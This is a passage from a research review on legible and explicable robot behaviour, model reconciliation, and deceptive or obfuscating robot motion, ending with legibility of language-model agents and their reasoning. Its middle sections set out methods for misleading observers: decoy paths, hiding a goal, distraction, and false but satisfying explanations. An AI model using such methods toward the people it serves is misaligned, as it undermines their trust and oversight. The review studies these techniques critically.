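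In both studies, people knew the situation or heard the phrase before they judged the movement. Their ratings therefore show that the movement suited its context, but not that anyone could have worked out the robot's state from the movement, as the user of an assistive arm must.

Other learned systems work without a language model. Hielscher and colleagues describe a diffusion model that responds to a nearby person's pose with adjustable expressiveness, but its training data came from experts and covered a single robot.

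### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Expressive movement leads people to expect certain abilities from a robot. Some viewers of the lamp-like robot in *ELEGNT* disliked movements that had no apparent reason, which one viewer took as a lack of attention. Viewers also reacted badly when the robot's movements didn't match what it seemed capable of. In one situation that Hielscher and colleagues tested, a robot was low on energy, and participants commented that they would still expect it to work normally.

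*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on expressive robots that make mistakes. Fifty men talked face to face with the robot Pepper and made decisions with it, such as choosing the most useful item for surviving on a desert island. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. It made eye contact, nodded and gestured for one group, and stayed still for the other. The first two conversations went well, but in the third the robot interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices illogically.

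Once the errors began, the robot's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half, and trust dropped sharply in both groups. The groups' brain responses differed. With the expressive robot, errors increased activity in two frontal regions, one that helps people detect broken expectations and one that helps them infer what others intend. Participants in this group who had more oxytocin in their saliva trusted the robot less. The researchers think the oxytocin reflected wariness here, although it is often called a bonding hormone.

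The study gives weaker support to the popular conclusion that expressive robots lose more trust. The abstract states that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging, and George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster with the expressive robot. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), written by four of the researchers, reports that errors damaged trust and influence with or without expression, and that expression changed how people's brains responded to the errors. The proposed link from brain activity through oxytocin to lower trust comes from exploratory analyses. The errors also always came last, when participants had about two hours of accumulated fatigue, although additional analyses with a varied order found small effects in the same direction. All the participants were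 men. The errors were conversational, so the results may not apply to a robot arm that reaches for the wrong cup.

The study does show that expression did not prevent the consequences of the robot's errors. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* found a similar result for politeness. People enjoyed and trusted robots more when the robots did their tasks correctly, and errors hurt opinions of a robot arm more than those of a mobile robot.

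These results seem to conflict with those for the PR2, which looked smarter when it reacted to its own failures. One difference is that the PR2 acknowledged its failure by showing disappointment, whereas Pepper kept nodding and gesturing as it gave bad advice. The PR2's viewers also had nothing at stake, since they were only watching a cartoon of the robot. Ayaz and colleagues plan to test whether a robot can repair trust by admitting a mistake or apologizing, which would show whether the PR2's advantage holds for people who depend on the robot.

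## Explicable plans and explanations that correct the person's model

A person can follow every movement a robot makes and still find its plan strange. Suppose someone sends a care-home robot to fetch tissues from a storeroom, and the robot takes the longer of the two corridors that lead there. The person already knows where the robot is going, so a legible policy would give them no new information. They are puzzled by its choice of corridor.

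The robot could take the corridor the person expects or explain why it doesn't. Both options depend on how the person's idea of the robot differs from the facts.

### Two models of the same robot

A planner works from a model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and the robot's actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The person also has a model of the robot, with the same kinds of parts, but its contents may differ. For example, they may think that a corridor is clear when it is crowded. The person judges the robot's plan using their own model, not the one the robot used to choose it.

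Explicability is the degree to which a plan agrees with what the person, given their own model of the robot, would expect. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, base it on the distance D between the robot's plan π and the nearest plan the person expects. In its simplest form,

explicability(π) = −min D(π, π′),

where π′ ranges over all the expected plans. D can be a difference in cost. If the person expects the cheapest plan, which they think costs 8, and they think the robot's plan costs 12, its explicability is −4. A plan that the person considers optimal scores 0, the maximum.

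An explicable plan can still be unpredictable. If both corridors were equally short, either would fit the person's expectations, but the person couldn't predict which one the robot would take. Sreedharan and colleagues also express explicability in the Bayesian terms used for legibility, where an explicable plan makes a catch-all hypothesis, like the earlier "broken robot" explanation, improbable.

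The robot can't simply plan with the person's model, because the plan they expect may be impossible or very expensive. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, therefore minimize

cost(π) + α · distance(π, expected plan),

where α sets how much extra effort the robot will make to avoid surprising someone. Their example is a robot that has to darken a room. Breaking the light bulbs may be its cheapest plan, but a person would expect it to close the blinds or switch off the lights.

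### Learning the distance from people's labels

Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance without specifying the person's model. People label each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve, such as "collect" or "store", or leave it blank if it makes no sense to them. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A conditional random field, a statistical model for labeling sequences, learns to predict these labels for new plans, and the planner uses the predictions to guide its search.

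The researchers tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. The robot could tell from markers which blocks were heavy, but people could not. Its most efficient plan could include extra moves that avoided lifting a heavy block but looked pointless. Thirteen people labeled videos of the most efficient and the explicable plans for eight towers. They saw a purpose in 97 percent of the actions in the explicable plans and rated those plans 9.65 out of 10 for how easy they were to understand. For the most efficient plans, the figures were 78 percent and 6.92. The researchers chose problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look strange, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday work.

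Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, write down the person's model and learn only the distance. They compare the robot's plan with an expected plan in three ways: by the actions in each, by the links where one action makes the next possible, and by the sequence of states. The distance between the actions is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

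where A and B are the sets of actions in the two plans. This measure ignores order. A self-driving car that changes lanes and then turns on its signal has used the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance is zero. The sequence of states distinguishes the two plans.

Twenty licensed drivers marked each action in a simulated car's plans as explicable or not. A regression model then learned to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. Ten people gave the explicable plans higher scores than the optimal plans on all 13 test problems. In six of these, the explicable plan was also optimal, so the car only had to choose a more explicable plan from among the optimal ones.

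A second test used a delivery robot, and nine people again gave the explicable plans higher scores. Under its optimal plan, the robot could put a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while under the explicable plan it carried them on separate trips in case the drink spilled. The person's model included a real risk that the robot's model left out, so correcting the robot's model might have been better.

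The search for explicable plans has to continue past the first solution, because each added action can make a plan more or less explicable. For example, a car that turns into a parking space, parks and then signals looks normal until the last action. The search by Kulkarni and colleagues keeps extending the partial plan that looks most explicable so far. After finding a complete plan, it continues looking for better ones, up to a limit on cost.

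### Correcting the person's model

When the plan a person expects is too inefficient, the robot can use model reconciliation, which means explaining its own plan by changing the person's model of the robot or task until the plan makes sense in it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) count an explanation as complete only if the robot's plan is optimal in the person's corrected model, so that no alternative looks better.

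One example uses Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may tip over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. The person's model lacks these three facts, and the robot can choose how many to explain.

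| Kind of explanation | What the robot explains | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full model difference | Driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso | 3 |
| Smallest sufficient explanation | Driving requires a tucked arm | 1 |
| Smallest explanation that stays valid | Driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it | 2 |

The one-fact explanation can fail later if the person discovers that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it. They will then expect a separate crouching action and think the robot has skipped a step. The two-fact explanation still works if the person later learns the third fact. Chakraborti and colleagues call this property monotonicity.

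To find the smallest sufficient explanation, the software starts with the person's current model, corrects it, and checks whether the robot's plan has become optimal in the corrected version. It tries every relevant single correction before moving on to pairs, so the first explanation that works is also the shortest. To find an explanation that stays valid, the software starts from the robot's model instead and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can leave out without any combination of them making the plan look wrong.

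Each check requires solving a planning problem, and each extra difference doubles the number of possible combinations. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18.5 seconds with three differences, 110 seconds with five and nearly two hours with ten. The explanations can be short. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, the smallest sufficient explanations contained two or three facts, and those that stay valid contained three to five. In a delivery domain, though, the robot had to explain at least four of five differences. The researchers created these differences by deleting random parts of the model, so results may differ for people's real misunderstandings.

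### Two corridors and a lift

In the storeroom example, suppose the person thinks the short corridor costs 8, but it is crowded and costs 16. The person correctly thinks the long corridor costs 12. The person also wrongly thinks the lift is broken, but no sensible route to the storeroom uses it.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and the explanation together by minimizing

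|E| + α · (C(π) − C*),

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, C(π) is the plan's cost in the robot's model, and C* is the lowest possible cost, here 12. This α weighs extra plan cost against explanation, so a larger α favors explaining. The plan must be optimal in the person's model after the explanation. With two facts to explain or leave out, the person's model has four possible versions.

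| Facts explained | Corridor the person then expects | Actual cost | Total to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 16 | 4α |
| The lift works | Short | 16 | 1 + 4α |
| The short corridor is crowded | Long | 12 | 1 |
| Both | Long | 12 | 2 |

Mentioning the lift only makes the explanation longer, so the robot should either take the short corridor without comment or take the long one and explain that the short one is crowded. Explaining is better when α is above 0.25 or, in the same units as travel, when the explanation costs less than 4. If a short sentence costs 1, the total cost is 13 for the long corridor and 16 for the short one. If the person is on the phone and an interruption costs 6, the total for the long corridor rises to 18 and the robot should take the short one.

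Chakraborti and colleagues consider a shortcut that is quick to compute, in which the robot reports only the differences that concern actions in its plan. The shortcut would fail here because the robot's plan doesn't use the short corridor, so the robot would never mention the crowd.

### How people give and use these explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue task, where rubble blocked some routes and a teammate had an inaccurate map. In the first study, 22 people each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the teammate's map. The twelve people who had to show only that the plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The other ten, who also had to use as little information as possible, mostly gave the smallest sufficient explanation.

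Participants were instructed to correct the map, so the study does not show that they would choose this form of explanation themselves. Many added written comments, which suggests that they did not think corrections alone were enough. Some also left out facts that the teammate could infer by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked can infer that the corridor is clear.

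In the second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's plan was the best possible or merely workable, and could ask for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged correctly. The study compared only different kinds of model correction, so it shows that people can use such corrections but not that they work better than other styles of explanation.

People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged this, since a correct judgment earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each explanation deducted 5. Asking therefore improved the expected score if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. People may also struggle to tell whether a plan is optimal, even on their own map. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper reports 382 plans that needed an explanation, but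 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324 plans.

On the maps, plans that needed less explanation also had higher costs. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts explained. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact explained, while fully explicable plans needed none but had a cost of 16. Some participants asked for explanations much more readily than others, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person.

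### When the robot does not know the person's model

In that study, the researchers drew the person's map, so they knew what it contained, but there is no such record of what a care-home resident believes about a robot. Kulkarni and colleagues built their model of drivers' expectations from the majority answers to a questionnaire and left out two questions on which opinions were divided. A model built this way describes a typical driver, and an individual driver may have different expectations.

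One remedy is to mark the uncertain parts of the person's model as possible instead of guessing. Sreedharan and colleagues explain that a model with k uncertain parts stands for 2^k possible models, so ten uncertain parts give 1,024. The robot can then look for an explanation that works in all of them, although it may tell people things they already know. For example, it can mention the crowd whether or not the person has heard about it. Most of these methods also assume that the person can find the best plan as reliably as the software, which is unlikely for anything complicated.

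Alternatively, the robot can wait for a question and infer the mismatch from that. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair-mounted arm under shared autonomy. If the user asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", they evidently believe that there is such a cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it. A language model picks out the object and the action, and the system compares them with the robot's own data in four steps:

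1. If the robot doesn't know this type of object, it says so.
2. If the action is available right now, the robot says that it can do it.
3. If the robot hasn't located the object in the scene, it says so.
4. If an unmet precondition blocks the action, the robot names it. Otherwise, it says that it has not been trained for the action.

The language model also matches the user's words to the robot's internal names, so "greenish cup" can match an object stored as "green_mug". The user can then contradict the explanation, for example by saying "But the microwave is open!", and the system changes the robot's belief. If the robot has missed an object, a vision-language model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The user and the robot can therefore correct each other, but a mistaken user can also give the robot a false belief.

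Besch and colleagues collected 40 test episodes and ran each one three times on a simulated copy of the robot. One of the researchers and a language model judged the answers, and the reported accuracy averages their verdicts. The system was right every time about missing objects, 78.8 percent of the time about unmet preconditions, and 78.1 percent of the time about how to recover.

Many of the errors about preconditions came from unusual names. The robot's database called a kitchen cabinet "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. A dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4 percent. But the researchers added it after examining the failures and retested on the same 11 episodes, so the improvement may be smaller in a kitchen where objects have other names.

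A vision-language model that received the camera image but not the robot's data did worse on all three tasks. This shows that the explanations need the robot's data, but it does not show that the four-step search works better than putting the same data into a single prompt. The system used a small local model, which also served as the automated judge, although its verdicts closely matched the researcher's. On the real arm, the experimenters asked the questions themselves, so a user study is still needed to learn whether people who depend on such an arm find the explanations helpful.

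### What people ask about

The system explains why the robot can't do something. It couldn't explain the choice of corridor, because Besch and colleagues leave explanations of optimality to future work. The earlier methods do explain why a plan is better than every alternative, but the person may be wondering about only one. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, distinguish questions about what a robot will do, how and why from questions such as "Why did you do this instead of that?" Some participants in the 2018 map study also compared the plan with particular alternatives or discussed costs.

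*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the person's question into a constraint on the planning problem. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, takes a similar approach to questions about, for example, replacing or omitting an action. The software builds a hypothetical model in which the plan must do what the person suggests, plans again, and compares the new plan with the original. If the person asks "Why not the short corridor?", the robot can answer that taking it would raise the plan's cost from 12 to 16.

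The robot can give this answer without knowing the person's model, because the person names the alternative in the question. But someone who thinks the short corridor costs 8 will want to know why the robot says 16. The robot then has to mention the crowd, the same fact it would have selected through model reconciliation.

The person may also ask why the robot has no plan at all. Sarwar extends model reconciliation to this case for systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities. The software looks for a small set of constraints that cannot all be met at once. A robot might explain that the trip takes 30 minutes and its battery will last only 20.

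### Explanations chosen to persuade

A true explanation can still mislead by omission. The search for the smallest sufficient explanation stops once the plan looks optimal to the person, which would also suit a designer who only wanted the person to agree. There may be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. A designer could therefore choose the most helpful one or the one people are least likely to question.

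An explanation that stays valid offers some protection, because the plan remains optimal whatever else the person learns from the robot's model. It doesn't help if that model is wrong or ignores something the person cares about. If the person wants the robot to avoid the long corridor because residents are sleeping there, the robot's cost of 12 needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues at least require every correction to agree with the robot's model, acknowledging that without this rule the robot could give explanations that are false according to that model.

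## Motion that hides or misstates the robot's goal

A planner that can work out what a person will infer from a movement can also pick a movement that leads them to the wrong inference. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, took the observer model behind legible motion and reversed the objective. Their planner looks for the path that minimizes

∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) dt,

which is the probability of the true goal added up over the whole movement.

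Suppose the hand is again reaching for the tissue at (2, 10), with the cup at (−2, 10). The legible detour through (3, 5) made the path 7 percent longer and gave the tissue a probability of 0.88. If the hand goes through (−3, 5) instead, the tissue's probability drops to 0.12, but the path is 27 percent longer because the hand has to come back across the table. Dragan and colleagues describe a general symmetry when there are two possible goals, in which the easier it is to be legible, the more extra effort it takes to deceive.

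### Exaggerating, switching and staying ambiguous

The researchers first asked six untrained people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. Three strategies emerged, and the planner can reproduce each by changing what it optimizes.

| Strategy | What the planner optimizes | Share of the untrained people's drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | Makes a decoy goal as probable as possible throughout | 67% |
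| Switching | Favors the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement, and the true goal in the others | 14% |
| Ambiguous | Keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible | 5% |

In another 7 percent of drawings, the disc moved to the wrong object in the normal way, then to the right one.

Exaggerating suggests a false goal, which Sreedharan and colleagues call deception, while an ambiguous path only withholds the true goal, which they call obfuscation. Someone who can't tell which object the arm is reaching for can wait or ask, but someone who is sure of the wrong object will act on the mistake. Obfuscation also lengthens the path less. If the hand moves straight ahead to (0, 8) and only then turns to the tissue, each object's probability stays at 0.5 until the turn, and the path is just 6 percent longer.

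Neither strategy can work for the whole motion if the observer sees everything, because the robot has to arrive at its real goal. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a radius around each goal within which that goal becomes the most likely. In the example, the tissue becomes more likely than the cup once the hand crosses the middle of the table, 78 percent of the way along the deceptive path.

### Whether the motion fooled people

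Dragan and colleagues showed 234 people part of the disc's movement and asked which of two goals it was heading for. The planner's exaggerated path, the animator's path and an untrained participant's path all misled people more than a straight path did. Near the end of the movement, the untrained participant's path misled people most because the disc appeared to hover around the wrong object. By then, 65 percent of people had recognized the true goal of the planner's smoother path. Overall, the planner's and animator's paths misled people about equally, although the test for equivalence fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

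In a second comparison, with 313 people, exaggerating was the most misleading strategy, followed by the ambiguous path and then switching. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were sure that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. Hiding a goal can therefore give people false beliefs even when the motion is designed only to leave them unsure.

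The exaggerated strategy also worked on a robot arm with seven joints, in a test with 120 people. Some participants reasoned as the observer model assumes, commenting that the first movement would have been an inefficient way to reach the other bottle. When the arm began to turn towards its real target, some dismissed the turn as an adjustment of the arm or hand.

### How people judged a robot that had tricked them

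In another study, 12 people played a game where they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would grab and take that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven people thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way.

After the deceptive round, people rated the robot as a better adversary and trusted it less, and both changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People also rated the robot as more engaging, but that change was not significant after the correction. Its intelligence rating rose by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, which was not significant (p = 0.11), although the paper's discussion lists intelligence among the significant increases. No comparison group played a third honest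 round, so part of the change may have come from losing a round or from playing longer.

One participant who saw the trick as intentional trusted the robot as much as before, because it had not broken any rules. Others accepted that it had played fairly but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

### Deception over repeated encounters

If a robot always heads for the decoy first, people can learn to choose the other object. Dragan and colleagues therefore worked out a mixed strategy, in which the robot lies with probability p. Always believing the motion gives a person the right answer with probability 1 − p, and always disbelieving it does so with probability p. One of these policies beats guessing unless p = 0.5, so the robot should lie half the time.

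The researchers tested this on 51 people over six rounds. In the first round, the exaggerated path misled everyone, while the ambiguous one misled about 40 percent. By the last round, the ambiguous path misled significantly more people than constant exaggeration did. The mixed strategy misled people most over the six rounds, but anyone who always believed the robot would have been wrong in four of them, so this advantage would probably shrink in a longer game.

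*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021) extended the test to 20 rounds with 60 people. The simulated robot could use any of the three strategies or go straight to its target, and it sometimes turned back at the last moment. It chose at random for half of the participants and favored strategies it had used less often for the other half. Participants moved a slider between the two targets as they watched. Their error ranged from 0, if they pointed at the true target throughout, to 1, if they pointed at the wrong one throughout.

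Errors fell over time with random choices but not with the adaptive method. The reported round-by-round errors, apparently for the adaptive group, started at 0.57 and then stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. A slider left in the middle would score 0.5, so by the later rounds the robot was mostly keeping people uncertain and no longer leading them to the wrong target. Afterwards, the adaptive group rated the robot 6.1 out of 7 for entertainment and 2.2 for trust. Ayub and colleagues collected no ratings beforehand or from the other group, so these ratings do not show how much the adaptive method contributed.

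Some planners still assume an observer who never learns. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, a 2026 method for one or more robots, models a passive observer who expects optimal paths. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced this observer with a neural network that saw about half of each trip, guessed which of five goals was the true one, and then learned from the complete path and the correct answer. Over 400 trips, the network learned to identify the true goal despite fixed strategies, and despite a planner that adjusted only to the network's latest guess. The researchers' planner, which also anticipates how the network will learn, hid the true goal better but took slightly longer paths.

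In a version with a pursuer, the robot's risk of being captured rose over time even with this planner, though more slowly than with the others. The planner also received the observer's full prediction after every trip, which a real opponent probably would not share.

### Plans that fit several goals

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) defines obfuscation for plans made of separate actions. The observer knows the possible goals but receives only partial information, such as "the gripper is holding something". After each observation, the observer keeps every state of the world that could have produced it. A plan is k-ambiguous if, when it ends, at least k of the possible goals could have been achieved given the states the observer has kept, and j-legible if at most j could have been. Both definitions ignore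 how likely each goal is, so a 2-ambiguous plan may still leave one goal far more likely than the other.

In the researchers' demonstration, a Fetch robot has to add sugar to a cup without revealing whether it is adding sugar or salt. It distracts the person by asking them to stir, then pours from an unlabeled container. Both ingredients remain possible, so k = 2. In the legible version, it asks the person to pass the labeled sugar, which leaves one possibility.

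Obfuscated plans often contain extra actions that serve only to confuse. In a block-stacking domain, they produced 9.3 observations on average, compared with 6.9 for legible plans. In a domain where a robot carries objects between rooms, the averages were 6.9 for obfuscated plans and 6.8 for legible ones.

An observer with the same planning software could run it for each goal and see which one produces the observed behavior. To prevent this, Sreedharan and colleagues have the robot draw k goals at random, including the real one, and give one of them to the planner. The robot then follows a plan that reaches its real goal but produces the same observations. If the goals are independent, even an observer with unlimited computing power has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the real one.

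### Clear to one observer and unclear to another

A football player may want to signal a pass to a teammate while hiding it from an opponent. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, showed that a robot can plan to do both if it knows what each observer can sense and already knows. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, two packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, and a truck must deliver two of the four. Only the friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer can narrow the six possible pairs to four. If it takes both from A, the friendly observer can identify the pair, while the hostile observer still has six possibilities.

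Yammanuru and colleagues apply the idea to continuous motion with their weighted sum of legibility scores. If L_o is the score for observer o and M_o is that observer's weight, which is negative for opponents, the goal is to maximize

Σ M_o · L_o (over friends) + Σ |M_o| · (1 − L_o) (over opponents).

The DUBIOUS planner can either move the robot as if towards a decoy while the opponent can see it, or penalize paths that enter the opponent's view.

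| Scene | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| | Decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Avoidance | 0.54 | 0 |
| Friend's view lies inside opponent's | Straight | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| | Decoy | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Opponent's view lies inside friend's | Straight | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | Decoy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The planner can make the robot's goal clearer to the friend than to the opponent when the robot can move where only the friend sees it. The opponent's zero means only that it never saw the robot, and it could still guess the goal correctly. When one observer's field of view lies inside the other's, the path becomes less clear to both. In the second scene, the objective weights the friend four times as heavily as the opponent, yet the planned path scores worse on that objective than the straight path (0.54 against 0.57).

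In the observer model, two people who see the same movement and reason in the same way reach the same conclusion, so motion alone can't inform one and mislead the other. To do both, the robot needs observers with different views or different knowledge, like the two observers of the truck. The results come from the observer model in an empty two-dimensional space, with no human observers.

### Explanations that are false but satisfying

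A robot can also mislead in words. If the corrections in model reconciliation don't have to be true, the search for an explanation can return any change that makes the plan look optimal. When the care-home robot takes the long corridor because the short one is crowded, it could say the short one is flooded, and the person would be just as satisfied.

Sreedharan and colleagues discuss two reasons a cooperative robot might deceive a teammate. It might shape the teammate's beliefs so that the teammate acts in a way the robot thinks is better for the team, or it might give a simple false reason because the true one would take too long to explain or understand. They compare this with the long debate over whether doctors may deceive patients for their own good. They also note that lying may take more computation, because a planner has far more false statements to search through than true ones.

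In the study, people without technical training seemed open to such lies when the team was guaranteed to benefit. A real robot can rarely guarantee that, because its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something the person knows. The person also still believes the lie after the robot has carried out its plan, and may call maintenance about the flood or send a colleague the long way round. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that people would judge a robot more harshly for a lie that went wrong than for an honest mistake.

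### Where deception may be acceptable

Games offer the clearest case for deceptive motion, because players expect feints and lose little by falling for them. People can also enjoy deception outside formal games. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built an arm that offers a cone and pulls it away, as Turkish ice cream vendors do. Ninety people each experienced a normal handover and a teasing one, with no warning about the tricks.

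People found the teasing version more enjoyable and engaging, but they rated the robot as less reliable, transparent, benevolent and safe. The drops in reliability and safety ratings were about as large as the gain in pleasure. The routine's length made no significant difference, and people who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who didn't. Kim and colleagues conclude that such tricks may suit entertainment, hospitality and retail but probably not healthcare, transport or industrial work.

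Deception is harder to judge in training. A practice opponent in sport has to feint to be useful. Dragan and colleagues also mention tricking physical therapy patients into using more force, which may help the patients but is easier to defend if they have agreed beforehand to a program that includes such tricks.

Privacy justifies hiding a goal better than it justifies suggesting a false one. A visitor has no right to know which medicine a care robot is fetching, and the robot can keep that private without misleading the visitor. Asking someone to stir in order to distract them goes further, because it exploits their willingness to help. If the resident and the visitor are watching the same arm, the robot should tell the resident its goal through a private channel such as a tablet.

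An assistant has more to lose than an opponent, because each deception weakens its honest signals. Suppose the user believes that the arm feints towards the wrong object in a fraction q of its reaches. The detour through (3, 5) then gives the tissue a probability of

0.88 · (1 − q) + 0.12 · q.

If one motion in ten is a feint, this probability is 0.80. If one in four is, it falls to 0.69, about the same as for a direct reach by a robot that never feints, so the extra effort of the legible detour gains nothing. At one in two, which is the best rate for an opponent in a long game, the user learns nothing from the motion and has to keep hold of the joystick.

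## Legibility in software and language-model agents

Even if a robot arm feints towards a cup, the user can eventually see it reach for a tissue instead. A software agent works through commands, web pages and documents, and much of what it does never appears on the user's screen. In many current agents, a language model chooses each action.

A user might ask a software agent to clear old files out of a shared folder, which the agent can do by archiving or deleting them. Its first steps, opening the folder and sorting the files by date, are the same either way, so they don't show which it will do. The agent can use several kinds of signal in place of motion to make its intent clear.

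| Signal | What the user can infer | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | The goal, if the user follows the agent's log | At the first action that fits one goal better than the others |
| Plan preview | The goal and the intended steps | Before any action |
| Progress report | What is finished, and perhaps what comes next | After some steps, before the rest |
| Written reasoning | The goal, the alternatives and any doubts | Often before the action, if the user has time to read it |
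| Question | Which options the agent is choosing between | Before the action that depends on the answer |

### Actions, previews and reports

Ordering actions to show a goal early carries over most directly from robots to software agents, because planners like the one Persiani and Hellström used never depended on motion. Suppose an agent will sort some files and then either archive or delete them. Sorting leaves the two goals equally probable. If the agent is nine times as likely to create an archive folder when it is going to archive the files as when it is going to delete them, creating the folder raises the probability of archiving to 90 percent. An agent that creates the folder first shows its goal before it touches a file, without taking extra steps. But if the agent is going to delete the files, there may be no harmless step that reveals this, and the first clear sign may be a deletion.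 The user also has less time to intervene than with a robot arm, which takes seconds to reach the wrong object, because an agent can delete hundreds of files before the user looks at the log.

A plan preview avoids this problem, but users may read only the first few lines. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) presents an algorithm for choosing which planned actions to announce first. For a message of a given length, it tries every combination of actions and picks the one that would tell the observer most about the plan. In a user study, the researchers compared this method with announcing the actions in order and in reverse order. They found that the actions that directly achieved the goal were the most informative on average, followed by those that best distinguished the plan from what the observer believed. A preview for the shared folder should therefore begin with "delete 340 files" rather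 than "open the folder".

The algorithm works with a conventional planner, so using it for language-model agents is still only a proposal. This use would also need an extra safeguard because a language model, unlike a conventional planner, can write one plan and then follow another.

Progress reports come too late to prevent the steps they describe, so they are most useful just before a step that the user can't undo. If they lag behind the agent's actions, they can cause a software version of mode confusion. A software agent can use the same calculation as a robot to decide whether to ask or act, and asking is worthwhile before a permanent deletion even when the agent is fairly sure. These recommendations extend the robot research by analogy and still need to be tested with people supervising software agents.

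Users may also want to question a plan before approving it. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that answers users' questions about plans made by an automated planner, such as why two goals conflict. According to *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), earlier methods of this kind, including model reconciliation, require discrete, labeled actions and states. A browser agent's clicks are discrete, but usually no one has listed their preconditions and costs to compare with the user's expectations, so model reconciliation for such agents also remains a proposal.

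### How early written reasoning becomes useful

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how early a weaker model can use this reasoning. Their method resembles the studies in which people guessed a robot's goal from part of a reach. They cut each chain off at many points, gave the beginning to small models, and checked whether those models could finish the problem correctly. Their main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points. For example, accuracy that rises from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 percent at four points gives a score of 60 percent, while accuracy that stays at 30 percent until it jumps to 90 at the last point gives 45 percent.

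Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, which solved competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They conclude in their abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, but their results are more mixed. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as Kimi and ranked third in transfer utility. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation across the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a tradeoff.

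The results show that short reasoning is not necessarily useful to a reader. Magistral-Small tied for second place in brevity but came last in transfer utility. The rankings changed little when a different small model served as the reader, so they do not depend on one particular model.

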